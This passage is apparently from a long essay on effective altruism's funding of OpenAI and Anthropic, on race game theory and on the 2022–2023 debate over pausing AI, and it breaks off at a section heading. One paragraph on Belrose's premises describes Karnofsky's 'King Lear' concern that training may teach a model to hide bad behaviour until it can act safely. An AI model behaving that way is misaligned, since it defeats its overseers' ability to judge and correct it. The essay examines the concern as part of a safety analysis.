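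Open Philanthropy also disclosed its conflicts of interest. Two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had picked OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". The disclosure does not show that Amodei or Christiano influenced the decision, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the advice came from people whose employer stood to gain.

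Within weeks, Hoffman (2017) criticized the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that if the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously an endorsement as a safety venture. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. That October, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, which had been working on AI safety for much longer, $3.75 million over three years, one-eighth as much (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2017).

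The $30 million grant may have mattered more than Hoffman supposed. It equaled 3 percent of the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced, but TechCrunch later reported that only about $133 million arrived, which would make the grant more than a fifth of all donations. This weakens Hoffman's inference but supports a simpler complaint, that effective altruists paid for a good part of OpenAI's early work.

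OpenAI was already more than a year old when Open Philanthropy's grant was announced, so the grant did not create it. An anonymous contributor to *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* makes this point and remembers Altman inviting Open Philanthropy to join without pressing it to. The contributor also says Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to tell what difference any one director makes. Karnofsky left in 2021, two years before the board tested its power by dismissing Altman.

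### Anthropic and its first investors

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several former colleagues. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports that they thought OpenAI was not careful enough. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a first investment round of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz also invested. His wife, Cari Tuna, told Forbes India that it was not obvious at the time that such companies would make money. In April 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX supplied about $500 million of a $580 million second round. FTX went bankrupt that November, and its administrators sold the stake in 2024 to help repay its creditors.

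The funding for Anthropic was investment, so the investors stood to profit if the company did well commercially. The OpenAI grant was different, since neither Moskovitz and Tuna nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI. In 2021, Moskovitz was both a personal investor in Anthropic and the main funder of a foundation that was trying to make all AI companies safer. He later moved his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle.

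Anthropic's founders took the inside strategy further by setting out to build a leading company themselves. In the 2013 race model, a strong newcomer can make the leader less safe. If the newcomer cuts the leader's advantage (D) from 0.2 to 0.1 while enmity (e) stays at 0.5, the leader's safety, D/e, falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The newcomer improves safety only if it later builds a large lead of its own, makes the teams less hostile, or changes what all of them regard as acceptable.

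One early decision supports the founders' claim to be different. The blogger henryaj points out in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that Anthropic had a version of Claude in private testing before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ngo, otherwise a severe critic, gives the company credit for not releasing Claude first. Waiting was a real sacrifice, but the result was the one in the two-company table where A waits and B does not. Anthropic's restraint can have delayed the rush into chatbots by a few months at most.

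### The case that effective altruists sped up the race

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, made the accusation in *Wired* in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released and FTX collapsed. She argued that effective altruism's wealthy donors were funding a race toward AGI in the name of safety, and she named OpenAI and Anthropic among the results. She was mostly concerned with present harms, such as biased systems and the exploitation of data labelers, so her argument does not depend on any danger of extinction. Ngo and henryaj take that danger seriously, and for them the charge is worse because it means the movement hastened what it was trying to prevent.

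The full argument has three steps: effective altruists gave the AI race money, talent and legitimacy; these contributions sped it up; and the time lost was worth more than the safety gained. A defender of effective altruism needs to refute only one of them.

Many AI safety specialists have doubts of their own. McLean interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked, among other things, what big mistakes their community had made.

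| View | Interviewees out of 17 |
|---|---|
| The community relies too much on abstract arguments | 9 |
| It is too insular | 8 |
| It communicates badly with the wider world | 6 |
| The existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind is probably bad | 5 |
| Too few people in it think for themselves | 4 |
| It is too cozy with the big AI companies | 3 |
| Advocating a pause in AI development is bad | 3 (one other favored a pause) |
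| It underestimated public outreach and policy | 3 |

Daniel Filan, one of the five who regretted the companies' existence or at least worried about it, compared the situation to climate activists founding three oil companies. Another interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT gave the public experience of AI and made politicians pay attention.

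McLean did not raise every subject with everyone, so the count of five is a minimum, and the other twelve did not necessarily approve of the companies. He chose people partly for their varied opinions and partly because he could reach them, and nobody from MIRI was available. The interviews show that regret about the companies was a respectable opinion within the field by 2024, but they do not show how common it was. They are also not wholly independent of the later retrospectives, since *Big Picture AI Safety* lists Ngo as an interviewee.

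### Money, talent and legitimacy

Money is effective altruism's easiest contribution to establish. It soon became a minor part of OpenAI's funding, because Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. It was decisive for longer at Anthropic, where FTX alone supplied about 70 percent of the $704 million raised in the first two rounds. Other investors might have stepped in, and some of the largest technology companies did after ChatGPT showed what the market was worth, but no one can know how many would have backed a small company with no product in 2021.

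The contribution of talent was probably larger. Around 2019, Dario Amodei was one of OpenAI's strongest advocates of scaling, which means improving language models by training larger ones with more computing power. He led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialized chips. According to henryaj, who draws on Karen Hao's history of the company, many of Amodei's colleagues doubted it would work. Amodei argued that safety researchers needed a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Ngo believes Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

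Christiano, Amodei and others also developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model toward the answers people prefer. The researchers saw it as a step toward supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. RLHF also turned models that only continued a text into assistants that followed instructions, which made them much easier to sell.

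ChatGPT grew partly out of a project called WebGPT, which let a model browse the internet. Ngo remembers its leader, John Schulman, saying it was alignment work because models would be more honest if they could look things up. This attracted several researchers who had come to OpenAI to work on safety. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

The grant and the Anthropic investments are easier to attribute to effective altruism than the careers of everyone who worried about AI. henryaj calls Amodei and Christiano early effective altruists, but Amodei rejects the label, and Ngo mostly writes about alignment researchers, a wider group. DeepMind's founders started their company in 2010, before the movement had a name, so EA can hardly be blamed for its existence.

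Legitimacy is harder to measure than money or staff. Ngo thinks that observers took Christiano's good judgment about the technology as a reason to trust OpenAI's strategy, and he could find no public criticism of the company from Christiano's time there. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed some of the scaling internally, but outsiders who saw only his name on the staff list could not have known. Nobody can say how many researchers joined OpenAI because people like him worked there. Open Philanthropy had listed greater legitimacy for safety work among the expected benefits of its grant, but the same endorsement could easily have lent legitimacy to OpenAI's other work.

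### Whether the race went faster

The clearest case of one company speeding up another involves Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. Around 2019 most senior people at DeepMind thought that AI needed something like a body, real or simulated, to become generally intelligent, and they paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. When Irving arrived, he could not reveal what he had seen at OpenAI, but he urged his new colleagues to catch up. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF that was important for Google's Gemini models. Ngo takes part of this account from Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. The account closely fits the 2013 model's finding that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another's capabilities.

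Defenders reply that Google and others were already investing heavily. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind all of these language models. In January 2020 Google announced Meena, a chatbot larger than OpenAI's GPT-2. These facts count against henryaj's suggestion that perhaps nobody else wanted to spend millions of dollars on training language models. Google had the method, the staff and far more money than OpenAI, but it was in less of a hurry to release a product, which also affects whether a race develops.

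Even Ngo does not accept Hao's argument that large language models could have come only from OpenAI, since computing power was becoming cheaper for everyone. The remaining disagreement is about how much later the methods might have arrived, and no experiment can settle whether it would have been one year or five. Ngo also finds the defense partly circular. Safety-minded people at OpenAI could say that another company would launch a chatbot if they did not, but the companies most likely to do so employed safety-minded people who were saying the same.

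Even the narrow question of how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's impact is hard to settle. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo points to OpenAI's tests, in which people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model with more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The evaluator Beth Barnes notes that the small model had probably learned the tastes of the people judging the answers. The tests are good evidence that RLHF made models more appealing, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT would have failed without it, since a duller chatbot might still have amazed people who had never used one.

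Another defense is that the work did speed up progress, but that this made the future safer. If nobody trained large models until 2030, when chips would be much cheaper, the first company to try could make a sudden jump and leave society no time to adapt. People in the field call this stored-up potential an overhang. Earlier progress reduces it by using up the easy improvements, so later progress is more gradual. Christiano used this reasoning to defend both RLHF and investment in language models. He thought it much better for the most powerful training runs to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a company already spending $10 billion has less room to speed up suddenly.

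The argument depends on something limiting progress later, usually the chip supply, but early success also increases that supply. Ngo cites a figure attributing 39 percent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI investment. He recalls Altman using the overhang in 2022 or 2023 to justify fast progress, and later hearing of Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. Safety researchers had offered similar reasons for speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness. If all of these accelerate along with chip production, little is left to slow progress later.

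Some acceleration is likely, especially at DeepMind, but the evidence doesn't establish how much. By 2022 several companies had reasons to build better models regardless of who had gone first, and the effect of a few researchers is hard to separate from the effects of cheaper chips and eager investors.

### Whether the gains in safety were worth it

Suppose, as an invented example, that each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and that having a careful company at the front removes 2 points. Founding the company would be worth it if it brought advanced AI forward by one year, which would add 1.2 points, but not if it did so by two years, which would add 2.4. A critic would need to know all three quantities, and nobody has a reliable estimate of any of them. People who are confident either way are relying mostly on their view of how well the extra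 time would have been used and how far they trust the company.

Defenders say that a safety-minded company changes what rivals and governments regard as normal. Their best example is the responsible scaling policy Anthropic published in 2023, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions. Governments were asking for such documents in the same period, so Anthropic's example may have been only part of the reason. A policy that rivals copy also does little good if they abandon it when it becomes expensive.

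Defenders also point to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal parts are doing. Anthropic made this an early priority under its co-founder Chris Olah, and even Ngo praises the team's first years. Skeptics answer that any company would have paid for this research, because customers do not want to depend on a system that nobody understands. Olah did early work of this kind at Google before Anthropic existed, which partly supports the skeptics, though it does not show that Google would have given him a large team.

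Comparing companies is one way to test the skeptics' claim. They all face similar customers, so if demand alone explained interpretability research, they should all do roughly the same amount of it. Large differences would suggest that the convictions of the staff matter, but would not prove that the research came earlier than it otherwise would have or that it prevents disasters. McLean's interviewees named interpretability among the most exciting areas of work, but one of them, Ajeya Cotra, thought that it had made no real headway and that testing models from the outside could deliver most of what people needed. The interviews ended in early 2024, and interpretability methods have improved since, but they may still not be good enough to certify a model as safe.

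Working inside a company also affects what people are willing to notice and say. Three of McLean's interviewees complained about closeness to the companies. McLean explains that employees may want their own company to reach human-level AI first, and that their contracts can limit what they say about it, sometimes for life. Ngo reread an old post that criticized the community for not challenging AI companies and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he feared the post would alienate OpenAI. His testimony is better evidence for the institutional criticism than any general claim about incentives, although he is recalling his motives years later.

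Staying out of the race also has drawbacks. In a reply to Ngo's post, a researcher from ACS, a small group in Prague, says that in early 2023 its members discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable, but published nothing about them and continued their theoretical work. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Pursuing those ideas might have made its members richer and better known. Organizations aren't rewarded for progress they choose not to make, which favors those who join the race.

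The same reply contains perhaps the best argument for having people inside. Daniel Kokotajlo became an influential critic of OpenAI because he had worked there and then left. Someone equally worried who had refused to join would have found it much harder to be heard. This benefit is real, but it depends on people leaving and speaking up, whereas the original strategy relied on them staying.

Ngo does not claim to know that the acceleration did more harm than good. He is firmer in charging that a community that set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities did the reverse, and then failed to hold its leaders to account. He wants people to state in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit publicly when those beliefs prove false. Open Philanthropy partly did this in 2017 when it published the questions it would ask about OpenAI, including whether the partnership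 had made a concrete difference. Outsiders can check whether a funder answers such questions even if they don't know how the AI race would have gone without that funder.

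## 2022 and 2023: the argument over slowing AI down

Until late 2022, few effective altruists who worked on AI strategy argued openly for everyone to slow down, although that is the most obvious remedy for a race. They talked about not speeding AI up, and about how companies might coordinate at a later, more dangerous stage. Most of them dismissed a campaign to slow the whole field, largely because of competition. The critics who changed the discussion accused them of overrating competitive incentives, whereas the usual charge is that they ignore them.

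### Why strategists avoided the idea

In August 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, whom many effective altruists read, set out the usual reasons for not slowing AI down in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (also known as *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*). He imagined Greenpeace and Exxon as one community whose members go to the same parties. He wrote that people who feared AI and people who built it lived like that, and that readers kept asking him why those who feared AI did not fight those who built it.

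One of Alexander's answers was that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt those that cared about safety. In 2022 those were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had safety teams and ties to the AI safety community. If their leaders gave in or their staff resigned, the lead would pass to companies that cared less, such as Facebook. Alexander asked whether readers would rather see superintelligence come from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044. Stricter American law might stop both, but then China might get there in 2048. He admitted that he had made up these dates, and wrote that if the real choice was between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might transform alignment research.

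He also wanted to keep the companies as allies, and called the case for turning against them "pretty slim". They paid for serious safety research and gave the researchers access to their newest models. Most future safety researchers were students and academics who liked AI research, and attacking their field might make them see the safety community as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Companies might also help draft regulation. Alexander disliked regulatory capture, but he would have accepted a rule that let only three big companies work on AGI, provided they had to do it slowly.

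Others thought a slowdown would fail even if people tried it. Yudkowsky wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes expected regulation to fail because voters, politicians and businesses like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also feared the attempt would make AI researchers regard safety researchers as enemies.

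*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander from AI Impacts, offers an explanation for the opposition to a slowdown that has little to do with strategy. Most environmentalists do not think the future depends on fossil fuels, but safety researchers and AI developers largely agree that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the best tool for building it. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to make AGI safe. If that is right, many strategists rejected a slowdown partly because they wanted what the companies were building.

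### Racing through a minefield

In *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, compared AI development to a race in which a single mine can endanger every runner. In his view, a cautious developer has to move fast enough that less careful rivals cannot overpower it, but slowly enough to avoid causing a disaster itself. If the cautious developers all stopped, he thought, the incautious ones would probably end up with the more powerful systems.

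Karnofsky hoped that companies would agree among themselves to slow down, perhaps by merging, and would share safety methods widely while guarding the details of their models. He also sketched a path to enforcement in which researchers would develop tests for dangerous systems and leading companies would promise not to build systems that failed them, as they began to do in responsible scaling policies in 2023. Investors and job applicants would press newer companies to make the same promise. Governments would later write similar rules into law and treaties, and watch for violations abroad. Once a cautious developer had a system it could trust, it would deploy that system quickly to help defend against dangerous ones.

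Karnofsky did not expect markets to produce any of this. Even if a safe system took only 10 percent more effort than a dangerous one, he was alarmed that so many developers might skip the extra work. He was a leader of Open Philanthropy, and he put rivalry at the center of the problem five years after the organization had left it out of its published case for the 2017 OpenAI grant. The weak point of his plan is that each developer decides for itself whether it is cautious. He warned in a footnote that developers would easily persuade themselves that their own systems were safer than everyone else's.

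### Grace's reply

On 22 December 2022, the day Karnofsky's essay appeared, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a long argument for taking a slowdown seriously. Grace (2022) complained of a double standard among people who had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but considered it delusional to try to persuade others to wait. She argued that strategists had rejected slowdown measures as a category without much thought, though she did not claim that any particular measure would work.

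As evidence that restraint is ordinary, she listed valuable technologies that societies have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have avoided editing the genes of human embryos even though no treaty obliges them to, and China imprisoned a scientist who did it. Commercial incentives can also be weaker than they look. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

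These cases refute the idea that no society can hold back a profitable technology. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a country that permits gene editing must wait decades for the edited children to give it any advantage, while a company can earn money from a better language model within weeks. Nuclear weapons, which Grace also lists, gave their owners an immediate advantage, and several countries had built them before the world agreed to limit their spread.

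Grace argued that coordination does not require a world treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost everybody knows it is a bad idea, and people avoid wearing Victorian dress in the street because it would look odd. If enough people came to see certain AI research as dangerous, job choices, company policies and local laws might change in many places at once. She also rejected the idea that asking for caution betrays friends at AI companies. Many of those friends say AI might cause a catastrophe, so caution serves their interests too. She wrote that if safety researchers keep quiet because companies might retaliate, they should call that fear of punishment, not cooperation.

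She worried less than most about ignorant regulators, since slowing an industry takes much less understanding than improving it. That answers the complaint that officials would write clumsy rules, but not Alexander's concern about who would obey them. A clumsy rule can still slow a careful company in California and let a careless one elsewhere overtake it.

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Grace thought that even one or two extra years could matter, because public opinion and relations between countries can change quickly. A commenter on *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* argues that most people who want to buy time want it for technical alignment work, which accumulates in a way that institution-building does not. The commenter doubts that even a century of such work would solve the problem, and now puts more hope in making people more intelligent.

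### When racing is the best move

Grace's most important argument is about the game that developers are playing. She starts with an ordinary arms race between two players who each own 10 units of wealth. Building weapons costs 1 unit, and if only one player builds them, that player takes everything the other owns. The cells show how much each player gains or loses.

| No risk of disaster | B waits | B builds |
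|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 0, B 0 | A −10, B 9 |
| A builds | A 9, B −10 | A −1, B −1 |

Building is better for A whatever B does, as rushing was in the first two-company table. In the next version, anyone who builds also creates a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which both players lose all their wealth.

| 50 percent risk of disaster | B waits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 0, B 0 | A −10, B −1 |
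| A builds | A −1, B −10 | A −6, B −6 |

A player who builds alone now spends 1 unit and has an even chance of gaining or losing 10, for an average of −1. A therefore does better by waiting if B waits, but still does better by building if B builds, because building then yields −6 and waiting yields −10.

The tables differ in the developer's estimate of the chance that building AI will destroy everything, including its own wealth. With Grace's numbers, if that chance is below 45 percent, building is the best choice whatever the other player does. Between 45 and 90 percent, the best choice is to do the same as the other player. Above 90 percent, a selfish player waits even if its rival builds.

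*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) gives a more general rule. Let W be the gain from winning with an AI that stays under control, and D the loss if the winner loses control of it. When a rival is waiting, building is better than waiting only if the chance of losing control is below W/(W + D). That limit is 50 percent if losing control is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if it is nine times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly put the risk at 10 percent or more. With a 10 percent limit, neither could justify racing against a rival that had reliably stopped.

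The condition that the rival has reliably stopped is very hard to meet. In the second table, waiting is A's better choice only if A is more than 80 percent sure that B will wait too. If the chance of disaster is 80 percent instead of 50, A needs to be only about 13 percent sure. Players who think disaster is less likely therefore need more trust in each other before they can stop.

Players may also disagree about the risk. Suppose A thinks that building brings a 60 percent chance of disaster and B thinks 5 percent. B will build whether or not A does. A knows this and expects to lose 7 units if it builds and 10 if it waits, so it builds too. One confident competitor is enough to restore the race, which supports the older view that a few careful companies cannot stop the race by themselves.

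The incentive to race also depends on how much the winner gains. Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, points out that nobody won a race for electricity in any lasting sense. Edison became rich, but every developed country has electricity and his descendants do not rule the world. If a lone builder in Grace's game gained 2 units instead of 10, building against a waiting rival would be worthwhile only when the chance of disaster was below about 8 percent.

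Grace also built a model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and each side's safety research partly helps the other. In one example, an unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival is racing as hard as it can, and committing fully to safety cuts a side's chance of winning from 50 percent to zero. That side should still work entirely on safety, because half of its safety work carries over to the rival, and a fairly safe victory by the rival is better than an unsafe victory of its own. Grace did not think the model was very good, but used it to show that intuition is a poor guide. An essay in Time similarly argues that rushing can be the losing move if the real winner is the AI.

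People often answer that the companies are clearly racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, replies that this describes their behavior, not their incentives. Chess champions could compete fiercely at an event that gave prizes only for checkers, but they would be making a mistake. She compares AI companies to cities rushing to haul wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and a city shouldn't want the biggest horse just because other cities are hauling theirs in.

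The distinction matters because companies use the race to justify imposing risks on everyone else, and because people who think a rival has no choice won't try to negotiate with it. But the players' mistakes also affect the outcome. If B wrongly believes that building is in its interest, and will build, A faces the same choice as it would if B were right. Grace accepted this in 2022, when she suggested combining restraint with trying to talk to the other side.

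In a later post, *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026), she asks why that attempt should be so hard for Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. All four are rich and well connected, and have warned of grave danger. She doubts that they have tried very hard to agree on a pause among themselves, or to reach the leader of China. One excuse is that a signed agreement to pause might be illegal under US antitrust law, but that law would not stop them from jointly asking governments to impose a pause.

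### The pause letter

OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks before Grace's essay appeared, and by early 2023 investors were putting large sums into similar products. Opinion among effective altruists was already shifting. In the comments on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* on the EA Forum, one reader wrote that the AI safety community had created the AGI race, and another thought that effective altruists might have to give up their close ties to the industry.

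In March 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, is close to the EA movement but does not speak for it. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

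The signatories wanted everyone to pause together because they understood the collective-action problem. But the letter did not explain how one company would check that another had stopped, and without such checks few companies could have been 80 percent sure that their rivals had. No leading company announced a pause. In April, Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Musk had registered his AI company xAI earlier in March, and he announced it publicly in July. He may have been a hypocrite, or he may have sincerely wanted everyone to stop while preparing to build in case they didn't.

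The letter was also too weak for some of the people most afraid of AI. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. In *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Gebru and several colleagues objected instead that the signatories were worrying about hypothetical powerful minds and neglecting the harm companies were already doing.

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement committed nobody to slowing down, but it made it harder to argue that a public warning would turn the companies into enemies, since their own leaders were now giving one.

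### Belrose's case that a pause would backfire

In September 2023, the EA Forum held a debate about pausing AI development. The most prominent opponent was Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, a group that develops and studies openly available AI models. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Respondents gave a different answer to each of her premises.

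Belrose began by claiming that alignment research depends on feedback. Nobody gets a complicated system right the first time, she argued, so researchers need to test their ideas on real models, and a pause would leave them with nothing stronger than GPT-4. She considered the years before large language models a kind of natural pause and thought alignment research had gone badly then. Supporters of a pause answered that researchers had barely begun to understand GPT-4 and could learn a good deal from it. A later EA Forum essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, adds that even if AI systems do most of the alignment research, the time they have before the next generation arrives still matters. Belrose's premise is a better argument for delaying a pause than for rejecting one. If research is most useful just before AI becomes dangerous, it makes sense to save the pause until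 then, a possibility Grace had raised in 2022.

Another premise was that alignment was going well and should continue to. Belrose argued that most children grow up with tolerable values even though parents and teachers cannot see or edit the wiring of their brains. Developers should have an easier task, because they can read every number inside an AI model and adjust it during training. Critics replied that developers can read billions of numbers without understanding them. Karnofsky had described a further difficulty, which he named after King Lear. It is hard to judge how someone will behave with power over you by watching how they behave without it. Training that punishes bad behavior might teach a model to hide that behavior until it is safe to act. The premise matters because anyone who accepts it has less reason to want a pause.

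Belrose also assumed that any realistic pause would leave some countries out. Talented researchers would move there, companies would rent computers abroad, and some work would continue in secret, so the most advanced AI would come from the countries with the weakest rules. This is Alexander's argument about careful companies, applied to countries. David Manheim, another contributor to the debate, answered that the moratorium worth having was an international one monitored by institutions, and that its serious supporters did not want a hasty national pause. Grace's examples suggest that countries sometimes adopt similar limits without a treaty, but they do not show that countries would do so for a technology their governments consider vital to security.

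Her last main premise was about what would happen after a pause. A realistic pause would stop large training runs, but companies would still produce chips and improve algorithms. If the computing power that a company can afford doubles every year, its first training run after a three-year pause could be eight times as large as its last one before it. Christiano had cited this kind of overhang in defense of early progress. A government could reduce the danger by lifting the limit in steps, with tests at each step, or by restricting the supply of chips, which Grace had listed among the ways to slow AI. A pause might also reduce spending on chips by making them less profitable. But all of these answers require a regime that lasts for years and that governments can adjust with some skill, which goes beyond the letter's proposal.

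Belrose later explained that she would oppose even an effective global pause, because the institutions needed to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. This makes her position harder to answer. A better treaty could address her other objection, that some AI development would escape any feasible pause, but it would also require more of the enforcement she fears.

### Elmore's case for going to the public

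Holly Elmore, who had begun organizing protests and later led PauseAI US, argued in the same debate that effective altruists should campaign openly. In *The Case for AI Advocacy to the Public*, she wrote that the movement had relied too much on private influence over companies and officials. She argued that ordinary people could understand the danger, and that "pause" was a simple demand that put the burden of proof on developers. She also thought public pressure would help insiders by letting them present their proposals as the moderate option.

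Polls gave Elmore some support. In a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute in 2023, 72 percent of American voters preferred to slow AI development down and 8 percent preferred to speed it up. But respondents gave up nothing by stating a preference, so the survey does not show how they would vote, or whether they would still want a slowdown if it raised prices or helped a foreign rival. Elmore's critics feared that protests would make AI safety a partisan issue, or lead to a crude law that missed the most dangerous systems.

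Belrose and Elmore mostly disagreed about whether to take political feasibility as given. Belrose asked what governments would plausibly do in 2023 and judged the result. Elmore thought advocacy could change what was plausible, as the letter had already begun to do. Neither had much evidence about how governments would act under sustained public pressure over AI, because nobody had yet applied any. The same lack of evidence limits the political criticism of the earlier strategists, who had paid attention to feasibility but treated it as fixed and done little to test it.

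### Wanting AI without a rival

Matthew Barnett, an effective altruist who argued against a pause during the debate, has since complained that opposition to fast AI development unites much of the movement more strongly than its other values. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he calls slowing AI a "sacred" value. He is a dissenter and may exaggerate, but Grace had found the idea of slowing AI close to taboo in 2022.

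One objection to the whole argument about races, which does not depend on any of the tables, is that developers and their customers want longer lives, medical breakthroughs and enormous wealth, and would want them even if there were only one AI company. Many executives are ordinary profit-seekers who think the risk is small, and they would die in a catastrophe like everyone else. On this view, AI development moves quickly because the people in charge think the benefits outweigh the danger, and those who want to slow it down disagree with them about facts and values. An agreement to slow down would not help much, since few of the parties feel trapped in a race.

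Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, takes a similar view of the companies. Part of his interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, is titled "The AGI race isn't a coordination failure". Wiblin says Karnofsky strongly rejects the idea that everyone wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. Karnofsky also thinks that humanity is taking far more risk than it should. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion that a mutual pause is not available, but the claim could still be true.

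The best reply distinguishes a permanent ban from a short delay. Few company leaders want to give up AI for good, but many of those who believe in the danger would probably like a year or two for testing before building something much more powerful, if they were sure they wouldn't fall behind. A company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on every sale while its competitor earns a large profit. Each company therefore accepts slightly more risk than its rivals, and this sets a new standard for the others. People who reject the competitive explanation have proposed a fair test of whether companies feel trapped. If they do, they should be lobbying for rules that slow everyone, including themselves. Few were doing so in 2023, and the 2026 calls to pace development matter here mainly as evidence on this point.

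The game in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* can represent both sides' views. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing to a rival is worth −4 because the rival's AI would still cure diseases, and losing control is worth −90. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 3 on average if nobody loses control. When developers put the risk of losing control below about 3 percent, they prefer a race to a mutual pause and would not want a treaty. Between 3 and 10 percent, they would all prefer a mutual pause, but each would break it unless someone enforced it. Above 10 percent, they would keep to the pause as long as they trusted the others to do so. The exact thresholds depend on the invented payoffs, but verification and enforcement cannot make any difference to a developer in the lowest range until it comes to see the risk as higher.

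## 2023 to early 2026: company safeguards under commercial pressure

No government had ordered a pause by the end of 2023, so any restraint had to come from the companies. People close to effective altruism had helped to design or run two safeguards. OpenAI had a nonprofit board that could overrule investors and dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic had a responsible scaling policy (RSP) that committed it to stop training larger models if its safety measures fell behind. Within three years, OpenAI's board had lost a fight with its chief executive and Anthropic had withdrawn this commitment. Critics cite both as proof that the movement trusts institutions too much.

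### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, with a cap on their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled its for-profit subsidiary. The directors owed their legal duty to the mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and not to investors. OpenAI warned investors that they might be wise to think of their money as a donation. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by 2023, had no seat on the board. The directors would also decide when OpenAI had built AGI, and Microsoft's license did not cover AGI.

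Six people sat on the board in November 2023, because three others had left that year and nobody had replaced them. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) were insiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo (who ran Quora), Helen Toner (a researcher on AI policy) and Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur). Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky gave up the seat that came with the 2017 grant. McCauley had been on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. D'Angelo and Sutskever had no comparable ties to the movement, and Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman without their votes.

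### Five days in November 2023

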